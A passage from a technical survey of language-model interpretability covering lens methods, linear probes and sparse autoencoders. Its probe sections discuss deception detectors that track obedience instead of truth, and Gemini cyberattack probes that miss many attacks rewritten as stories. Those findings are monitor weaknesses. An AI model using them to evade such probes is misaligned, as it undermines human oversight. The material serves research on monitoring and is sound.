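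The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on the factual questions and the evocative passages, and large on the other four. The tuned lens found almost nothing on the evocative passages and the couplets. At the positions tested in these two sets, the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token reveals little of interest.

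One of the factual prompts shows this pattern, with the model having to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". From lower to higher layers, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but it gave meaningless fragments below depth 58, on a scale from 0 to 100. The tuned lens gave "red" from depth 38 onwards, and at some layers it ranked "Mars" below "red".

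This test somewhat favours the J-lens because it counts only concepts that differ from the output, so a lens trained to predict the output is at a disadvantage. The two intervention tests are fairer because they measure whether a direction affects the model's output. In the removal test, the researchers took each lens's vector for the intermediate token and set the activation's component along it to zero. On the factual questions, removing the J-lens vector changed the output distribution about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing either of the other lenses' vectors. In the swap test, they exchanged one intermediate concept for another and counted how often the model's top answer changed to match. Swaps along the J-lens vectors succeeded substantially more often in all three sizes of Claude tested.

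Edits through the logit lens and the tuned lens did well in Bhalla and colleagues' comparison, so Barez and colleagues' conclusion that the two lenses are of little use for intervention is too strong. The Claude results show only that the J-lens vectors have larger effects.

The order reverses on next-token agreement. The tuned lens came closest to the model's own prediction at every depth, and the J-lens was further from it than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength of the J-lens, since the directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that changed it most. Wang and Reid found something similar on Qwen3.6-27B. When they read from 39 layers before the target, the J-lens's top token matched the model's final output only 2 percent of the time, but the lens still recovered "Italy" from the prompt "The currency used in the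 country shaped like a boot is". They explain that over long distances the Jacobians of different prompts point in different directions and mostly cancel when averaged, leaving only the few directions that the prompts share.

Much of the J-lens's lead over the logit lens may come from its use of later positions. Nanda interprets the variations tested by Gurnee and colleagues as showing that a J-lens restricted to the current position is only mildly better than the logit lens in these tests. Gurnee and colleagues told him that even this restricted version seemed better to them in the earlier layers, an advantage the tests may miss because they count a concept as found if it appears at any layer.

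### What the tuned lens learns in early layers

In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, none of the three lenses gave meaningful readings, and their top tokens almost never agreed. The tuned lens still predicted the output better than the logit lens in these layers, even though the two lenses' vectors for each token pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of about 0.9).

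Almost all of the tuned lens's advantage in these layers came from the vector b. When Gurnee and colleagues removed it, the difference between the two lenses' predictions fell nearly to zero, so the matrix A was close to the identity. The vector b is the same for every text. It can improve the average prediction by making common tokens more likely, but it carries no information about the particular activation. Low perplexity in an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the tuned lens has extracted any information from the activations there.

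The J-lens vectors in the same layers were nearly perpendicular to those of the other two lenses. They became more aligned with the logit lens's vectors between depths of about 38 and 58, where concepts most often appeared in the J-lens readout but not in the logit lens readout. From a depth of about 62, these concepts began to appear in the logit lens readout too, and in the last few layers all three lenses converged on the next token.

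### Where the J-lens falls short

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens is most useful between about 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth. Even there, some readings make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often. They also could not tell whether the early layers lack concepts the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read them.

A lens can miss meaningful concepts that are present in the activations. Wang and Reid studied Ouro-2.6B, which passes each text through the same 48 layers four times. A J-lens aimed at the final output gave only punctuation in the first three passes. When they fitted a separate lens for each pass, aimed at the end of that pass, meaningful concepts appeared from the second pass onwards.

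Like the logit lens, the J-lens is limited to single tokens. For a question that depends on photosynthesis, its closest result was the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tested a variant for whole words, the template lens, with about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word would appear, averaged the activations at that point, and compared this average with those of other words. The template lens found "photosynthesis" and worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as words grew longer. But the template lens sometimes gave the answer prematurely, in early layers, as the tuned lens does. The template lens approximates the J-lens only if activations are roughly Gaussian, so this fault suggests that they are not.

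The vocabulary determines which concepts have a token. Nanda and two of his students fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts and reproduced several of the original experiments. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, and the J-lens showed some that mean roughly "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences. After a line that could be prose or verse, for example, these tokens appeared shortly before "song" or "poem". Subtracting their vectors made the model worse at working out the context. This result is preliminary. An English vocabulary would have had no single token for that state. The group also tried a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 processors, and the lens seemed to work reasonably well.

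In the failed replication on GPT-2, by contrast, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is unsurprising, because the main measure was the rank of the model's next token, on which the J-lens also did worst in Claude. But the post also tested tokens up to five places ahead, where the J-lens should have an advantage. At the layer tested in GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave those tokens thousands of times less probability than the logit lens did. The post didn't test for intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so these results do little to undermine the findings on larger models. They do suggest checking the J-lens against the logit lens before relying on it in a small model.

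### The R-lens and the J++ lens

The R-lens is meant to improve the J-lens on early layers. It computes J in the same way but changes the rules of backpropagation, on the theory that errors build up as derivatives pass through many nonlinear functions. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes three changes. The backward pass treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, and does the same with the nonlinear part of the MLP's activation function. It also splits the credit evenly between two signals that the MLP multiplies, instead of counting it twice. These changes leave the model's outputs the same and add negligible computation. The public collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* contains matched pairs of the two lenses, each fitted on 25 prompts, for direct comparison.

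On prompts similar to those of Gurnee and colleagues, the R-lens found intermediate concepts more often than the J-lens in every model except the smallest of each type. The advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Concepts also appeared at earlier layers with the R-lens. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared on the word "sushi" at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens did not find it at any layer.

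The post concludes that the early layers contain concepts the model could put into words, and that the J-lens fails to read them. An ablation test on 30 multi-step questions supports this. In nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction. Two smaller models were exceptions when the researchers edited only the first half of the layers. The earliest readings may still be misleading. At layer 2 the activation may hold little more than the word "sushi", and the averaged matrix, which summarises all the later layers, could itself supply the step to "Japan". The modified derivatives also no longer give the model's true first-order response, which was the original justification for the J-lens.

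Another way to improve the lens is to leave the less useful positions out of the average. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total. Keeping only the 20 percent of pairs with the largest Jacobians raised the average number of grid cells showing the intermediate concept from 18.7 to 22.1, but did not help on multi-step factual questions. Keeping only 1 percent made the lens worse than the original.

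Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, go further with the J++ lens. They group the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster, and combine these with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. They also adopt the R-lens's backward pass and filter out tokens that recur for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace J directly. In their tests, they found intermediate concepts more reliably with it than with the J-lens or the R-lens, but they call the work preliminary. Learning the weights also reintroduces some of the fitting that the J-lens avoided, so the J++ lens's results depend more on the examples used for fitting. A guide to the growing number of variants, *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), points to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for comparing such lenses on common tasks.

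## Training a probe for a concept chosen in advance

The lenses rank tokens, so they are of little help with a concept that no token names, such as whether an answer is wrong or whether a request is an attempt at hacking. A probe can look for such a concept directly. Training one leaves the language model itself unchanged and takes five steps:

1. Collect texts and label each one 1 if it has the concept and 0 if it does not.
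2. Run the model on each text and record the activations at one layer.
3. Reduce each text's activations to one vector x, for example by taking the last token's activation or the average over all tokens.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from x.
5. Test the classifier on texts from a different source.

The usual classifier is logistic regression, which gives the probability that the concept is present:

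p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The vector w is the reading direction, and b sets how high w·x must be before p passes one half. With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the toy activation (2, 1) has a score of 1, so p is about 0.73. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, where y is the label:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A simpler method subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other, so w = μ₁ − μ₀. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) also describes a refinement that multiplies this difference by the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹. Suppose the class means are (2, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference, (1, 1), weights both coordinates equally. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 4, the refinement gives (1, 0.25), which puts less weight on the noisier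 second coordinate. The simple difference remains popular for steering because the w that classifies best is often a poor vector to add to the activations.

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, used a model's activations to predict whether its answer to a trivia question was correct. Their classifier was a random forest instead of a logistic regression, and its input was the activation at the first token of the answer. On LLaMA 3 8B, it was right 75.9 percent of the time, 6 points better than always guessing "correct" (69.9 percent). On Qwen 2.5 7B, it was right 78.2 percent of the time, 21.5 points better than always guessing "correct" (56.7 percent).

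Many papers report the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the examples

Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on held-out examples, which is often near the middle of the model. This method can mislead when the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt earlier lie detection probes. For two of them, held-out examples from the training source would have selected layers 4 and 5, while a separate set of role-play examples favoured layers 22 and 36.

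Which tokens a probe should use depends on where the evidence is. The last token suits a judgement about a whole text, because attention can bring information there from every earlier position. An average over tokens suits a property spread through the text, and a maximum suits one that appears briefly. If ten tokens score 5 and all others score 0, the average is 0.5 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.0005 in a text of 100,000, while the maximum is 5 in both. But the maximum is more likely to give a false alarm in a longer text, because more harmless tokens could score high by accident. An attention probe is a compromise that learns how much weight to give each token.

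The number of examples needed varies with the concept. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on Gemma-3-27B with conversations written by other language models. For high-stakes situations and harmful replies, 80 conversations were nearly enough, but probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction kept improving with 350 or more. Instruction-following was no harder to learn within one kind of conversation, since for all three concepts a typical kind needed only 7 to 11 examples of its own to bring half of the possible improvement. The concepts differed in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on the others, with an AUROC of 0.98 for high stakes, 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for instructions. A concept that takes many forms therefore needs examples of each form.

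When a behaviour is rare, there may be few positive examples to train on. With 1 to 10 positive examples, Tyagi and Heimersheim got better results by using all the available negative examples than by using equal numbers of each. For their five best probes, this raised the AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Using a language model to write more positive examples helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but the probes got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, apparently because they were learning the style of the generated text.

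### How much of the accuracy belongs to the probe

Three groups independently introduced linear probes of intermediate layers in 2016. One group, Alain and Bengio, compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last layer they measured. The later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than its pixels do, so the falling error means that the category became easier for a linear classifier to extract.

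A more powerful classifier can do some of that work itself, so its accuracy may say little about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe on these tags. ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task:

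| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe's 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the same probe can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points but removed much of the probe's capacity to memorise.

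Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words, which are easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but a control task always gives it the same random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the random tags are easier to learn from activations that make the word easy to identify, so a high control score is not due to the probe alone. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same activations.

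The idea extends to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the study trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

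### The Othello board

A probe can also fail because its labels do not match the way the model organises the information. The best-known case is the Othello model described earlier. Linear probes could read the board from its activations once the labels changed from black and white to "mine" and "yours". Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small GPT, with eight layers and activations of length 512, on 20 million random legal games in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs flips them. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "A4", without a board or any rules. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, down from 93 percent.

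To test whether the model represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of squares, not much better than the 27 percent on an untrained copy of the model. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 percent at the best layer. Their error stayed above 25 percent on the untrained copy, whose activations still preserved some of the moves, so the hidden layer alone could not explain the low error. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

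In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the model but changed the labels, which raised the accuracy of linear probes to 99.6 percent at the best layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for the new labels, ranging from 90.8 percent at the lowest layer to 99.5 percent.

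A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ, so its colour is the product mt. A linear probe that reads m and t computes a score of the form

w₁m + w₂t + b

The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2b, and so do the scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The score therefore cannot be positive for both black cases and negative for both white ones. A hidden layer can compute the product of the two numbers, which is how the nonlinear probes could recover the colours.

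In Nanda and colleagues' tests, linear probes for colour were at most 75 percent accurate, which fits this explanation. About 53 percent of squares were empty, and a linear probe can identify those. If it guessed the colour of the remaining 47 percent and got half right, it would score about 76 percent.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses these directions. To flip a disc, they added the "mine" direction for its square to the activations, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' earlier method, which adjusted the activations step by step using a nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12.

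A failed probe is evidence against one description of the information, but the information may still be there under another. Someone who had tried only linear probes for colour might have concluded that the model had no usable representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and add that whether a representation is linear depends on the label. A neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance might be the more natural quantity in a formula for gravity.

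### Spurious correlations

A classifier uses whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the concept its labels are meant to capture. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how early probes for truth failed on negated statements, which suggests they had learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training data. Probes for harmful requests can have a similar fault. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), they flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

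Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published probes for truth, lies and deception. They had Llama 3.3 70B and two other models answer factual questions, first as a normal assistant and then as a character such as a flat-earther, who gave false answers. Most probes separated true from false answers well, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. However, the false answers always followed a prompt describing a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed true and false answers after the same character prompt.

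They also built a test that sets truth against obedience. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is right but breaks the formatting instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. The table gives the AUROC on Llama for probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, Cooney and colleagues, and Cundy and Gleave, and for the new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained:

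| Probe | Training examples | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill | Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Cooney | Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Cundy | Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
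| Von Klinski | True and false statements, some with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC near 0 is more revealing than one near 0.5 because it shows that the probe separates the answers consistently, but in the wrong order. Cundy and Gleave's probe scored 0.032, almost always ranking the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. On this test, it detected something closer to obedience than to truth. An ordinary held-out test would not expose the problem because truth and obedience are correlated there too, so the test data have to include cases where the two differ.

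The new probe is a logistic regression like most of the others, and the improvement came mainly from its training data. Some of its examples instruct the model to answer wrongly, so the obedient answer is the false one, and the perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. The 0.976 is better evidence because the training data contained no characters. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney and colleagues' probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

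These results also depend on a debatable definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the normal assistant would say. A probe that follows the character's beliefs fails by this definition, but it might be useful for checking whether the model is speaking in character.

### Shifts in the data

A probe can also fail on new data when it has found the right concept. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of them on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens in which the request was surrounded by ordinary code:

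| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention, maximum over ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

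The probes in the first two rows both learn w by averaging over short prompts, and differ only in how they combine the token scores afterwards. When the linear probe used the maximum score, it found nearly all of the long attacks, so w still picked out the harmful passage and averaging had diluted that passage's score. But using the maximum also caused false alarms, including on 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

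Kramár and colleagues preferred the last probe in the table, which takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and then uses the highest average. It handled long prompts well without being trained on any. Adding long prompts to the training data also worked, but training then took 22 times the computing resources. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs alongside Gemini. The probe still missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, so a probe that copes with one change in its inputs can still fail on others.

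Some shifts move all the scores up or down without changing their order. The AUROC then stays the same, but a fixed threshold flags too much or too little. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. The same probes transferred better between models, keeping a similar AUROC on two successors of the model they were trained on, although the direction for harmful requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Anyone deploying a probe therefore has to measure its error rates at the chosen threshold on data from the setting where it will run.

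*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes an attempt to keep only the dimensions of the activations that work on new data. Ranking the dimensions by their usefulness on the training data failed to find them, and so did ranking them on the new data. For now, training on varied examples is a more dependable way to help a probe generalize.

### What a probe leaves out

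A probe measures one concept, which its training dataset defines. A probe trained on facts that follow an instruction to be dishonest measures whatever distinguishes those activations, even if it is called a "deception" probe. Training more probes covers more concepts, but someone has to think of each concept and label data for it.

Probes can be accurate and still miss other information that the model represents. The Othello probes, with three outputs for each of the 64 squares, described the board almost perfectly, but they did not reveal that the model also records which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues found this only after they labeled the flipped discs and trained another linear probe. Its F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was 97 percent.

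## Learning a dictionary of features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions, called its dictionary, from activations alone, whereas a probe needs a concept chosen in advance. The SAE is trained to rebuild each activation by adding up a few of these directions. If the superposition hypothesis holds, the directions may be the model's own concepts. But training only rewards rebuilding the activations in this way, so it does not establish that the directions match anything the model uses.

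An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, and that layer holds the features:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature, its reading direction. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per feature, its writing direction. The function σ sets most features to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices and the bias vectors b_enc and b_dec to make this loss small on average:

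‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. Without the second term, the SAE could rebuild x perfectly by using d or more features for every input, and z would be no easier to read than x.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used the same vector to read and write each feature, because they thought the direction that detects a feature should also define it. Many later SAEs start with equal vectors for reading and writing, then train them separately.

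### Three ways to keep few features active

The natural sparsity penalty is the number of active features, written L0. But a small change in the weights usually doesn't change this number, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use it. The three common designs solve this problem in different ways.

The oldest design combines ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros, with an L1 penalty, the sum of the feature values. As Barez and colleagues explain, it also needs decoder columns of fixed length. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty by halving every feature value and doubling every column, without making the features any sparser. The L1 penalty also makes feature values too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose x = (2, 0) and the only feature has the vector (1, 0). With feature value z and penalty weight λ, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is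 smallest at z = 2 − λ/2. If λ = 1, the feature value is 1.5, although 2 would rebuild x exactly.

TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty and causes no shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested for shrinkage by keeping the same features active in trained SAEs and searching for the values that best rebuilt each activation. The values tended to rise in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK ones. TopK uses the same number of features for every activation, even though a comma may need fewer than a difficult word. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so some can use more than k features and others fewer.

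JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, a score of 2 stays 2 and a score of 1 becomes 0. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* that training can then penalize L0 directly, because it uses an approximate gradient near the threshold. In Barez and colleagues' survey, JumpReLU has the best reported reconstruction for a given number of active features but needs the most tuning, while TopK suits a small budget.

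### What a one-step encoder misses

The running example shows a weakness that all three designs share. If the dictionary contains the unit vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and the encoder takes their dot products with x = (2, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and 2.12.

| Method | Feature values | Reconstruction | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score only | 0, 0, 2.12 | (1.5, 1.5) | 10% |
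| Two highest scores | 2, 0, 2.12 | (3.5, 1.5) | 50% |
| Solving for the best values | 1, 0, 1.41 | (2, 1) | 0% |

Adding a second feature makes the reconstruction worse. The first and third vectors overlap, so both dot products count the same part of x, and the sum overshoots. These two features can still rebuild x exactly, since (2, 1) = 1·(1, 0) + √2·(1, 1)/√2. Finding the values 1 and √2 requires solving for both together, which researchers call sparse coding. Another exact solution is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1), but an L1 penalty favors the first solution because its values add up to 2.41 instead of 3.

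A trained encoder can do better than this one because its rows need not equal the dictionary vectors. The rows (1, −1) and (0, √2) give exactly 1 and √2 for x = (2, 1). But they fail for (1, 2), where the second row gives 2√2 for the third feature instead of √2. For positive coordinates, the third feature should be √2 times the smaller of the two. An encoder with a second layer could compute this minimum, but a single weighted sum followed by ReLU cannot.

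O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of this. If two or more features can be active at once and there are more features than dimensions, a one-step encoder must encode some activations incorrectly, even when a slower method could recover every feature. This shortfall is called the "amortisation gap". *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding, meaning that it learns one quick rule in advance instead of solving a new problem for each activation. On GPT-2, O'Neill and colleagues found that encoders with extra layers can give more interpretable features. An inactive feature therefore does not prove that its direction is missing from the activation, because the dictionary may contain the right vector while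 the encoder fails to select it.

### Choices before and during training

SAEs are usually trained on the residual stream, the output of an MLP or the output of an attention block. He et al. trained SAEs on all three in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, then ran the model with the SAEs' reconstructions in place of the original activations. The model kept more of its performance with the residual-stream and MLP SAEs than with the attention SAEs. For MLPs, Barez et al. recommend a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the MLP's output from its input and so describes what the MLP does.

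Results also depend on which layer's activations the autoencoder is trained on. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, and layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small, because such layers should contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. In Qwen3-1.7B, reconstructions worked well in the first two layers, much worse in the next few, and gradually better after that.

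Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls along a predictable curve as the dictionary gets wider, and that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error. But low error alone is a poor guide to choosing the width. As they point out, an infinitely wide SAE could give every activation its own dictionary vector and reconstruct it with one active feature, without revealing any structure.

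The number of active features is commonly set between 32 and 150. In tests by He and colleagues, raising it from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but improved the model's predictions when it ran on the reconstructions. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that with more active features, simple token patterns explained each feature less well, but single features matched known concepts better and ablating one affected fewer output tokens. These trends did not hold at 512 active features, which is close to the model's 768 dimensions.

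SAEs are usually trained on text similar to the language model's own training data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, which took about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. Narrower data can suit the study of a specific task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 small predicts which of two people in a sentence receives an object. Editing a detail such as a person's name required changing fewer features in SAEs trained on sentences of this kind than in SAEs trained on general web text. Dictionaries they built from labels did better than both kinds of SAE.

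Finally, some features stop firing during training and never recover, because a feature that is always zero gets no gradient. Gao and colleagues found up to 90 percent of features dead when they did nothing to prevent this. They reduced this to 7 percent in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that the same kind of loss left almost all of its SAEs with a negligible number of dead features.

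### From small models to open suites

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. In their automated tests, SAE features were easier to interpret than single coordinates, random directions or the directions found by principal and independent component analysis, though their advantage shrank in later layers. One feature fired almost only on apostrophes, and ablating it mainly lowered the score of "s", the token that follows the apostrophe in "let's".

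The other founding paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken and colleagues, appeared in October 2023 and studied a one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton and colleagues, followed in May 2024 and studied a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Both are in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The largest dictionary for Claude had 34 million features, but according to Gao and colleagues only 12 million of them were alive.

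In June 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. When they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. By a more common measure, the same SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the performance lost when the activations are set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream damages predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure.

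Open suites of SAEs have since been released for models that anyone can run. Google's Gemma Scope covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models, Llama Scope covers Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3. *Qwen-Scope*, from May 2026, covers every layer of seven Qwen models. Each of its SAEs has about 32,000 to 128,000 features, with 50 or 100 active at a time. A June 2026 suite by He and colleagues covers instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, with dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features for the smallest model.

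### What a reconstruction score can hide

Researchers most often report the variance explained, which is 1 minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − mean activation‖²

A score close to 100 percent looks conclusive, but Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that it can mean very little. Many language models produce enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, which serve to attract attention to those tokens. As a result, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of the models they tested. An SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of its error lies elsewhere. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

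FVU outside the direction ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

When the dominant direction holds 99.9 percent of the variance (w = 0.999), the fractional error on the remaining variance is about a thousand times the reported error. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

They also compared the two errors in published SAEs:

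| SAEs | Language model | Sparsity method | Error outside the direction ÷ reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | GPT-2 small | TopK | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | JumpReLU | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | TopK | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | JumpReLU | 2.1 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | TopK | 98.8 |

The last figure overstates the problem because the Qwen team left the most extreme activations out of training. When Delisle and Tan left them out of the test as well, the ratio fell to about 1.03. OpenAI's SAEs avoid the problem by normalising every activation first. Another remedy is to remove the dominant direction from x, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back to the output. This cut the error outside that direction by 33.9 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9 percent for the other models tested.

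### Splitting and absorption

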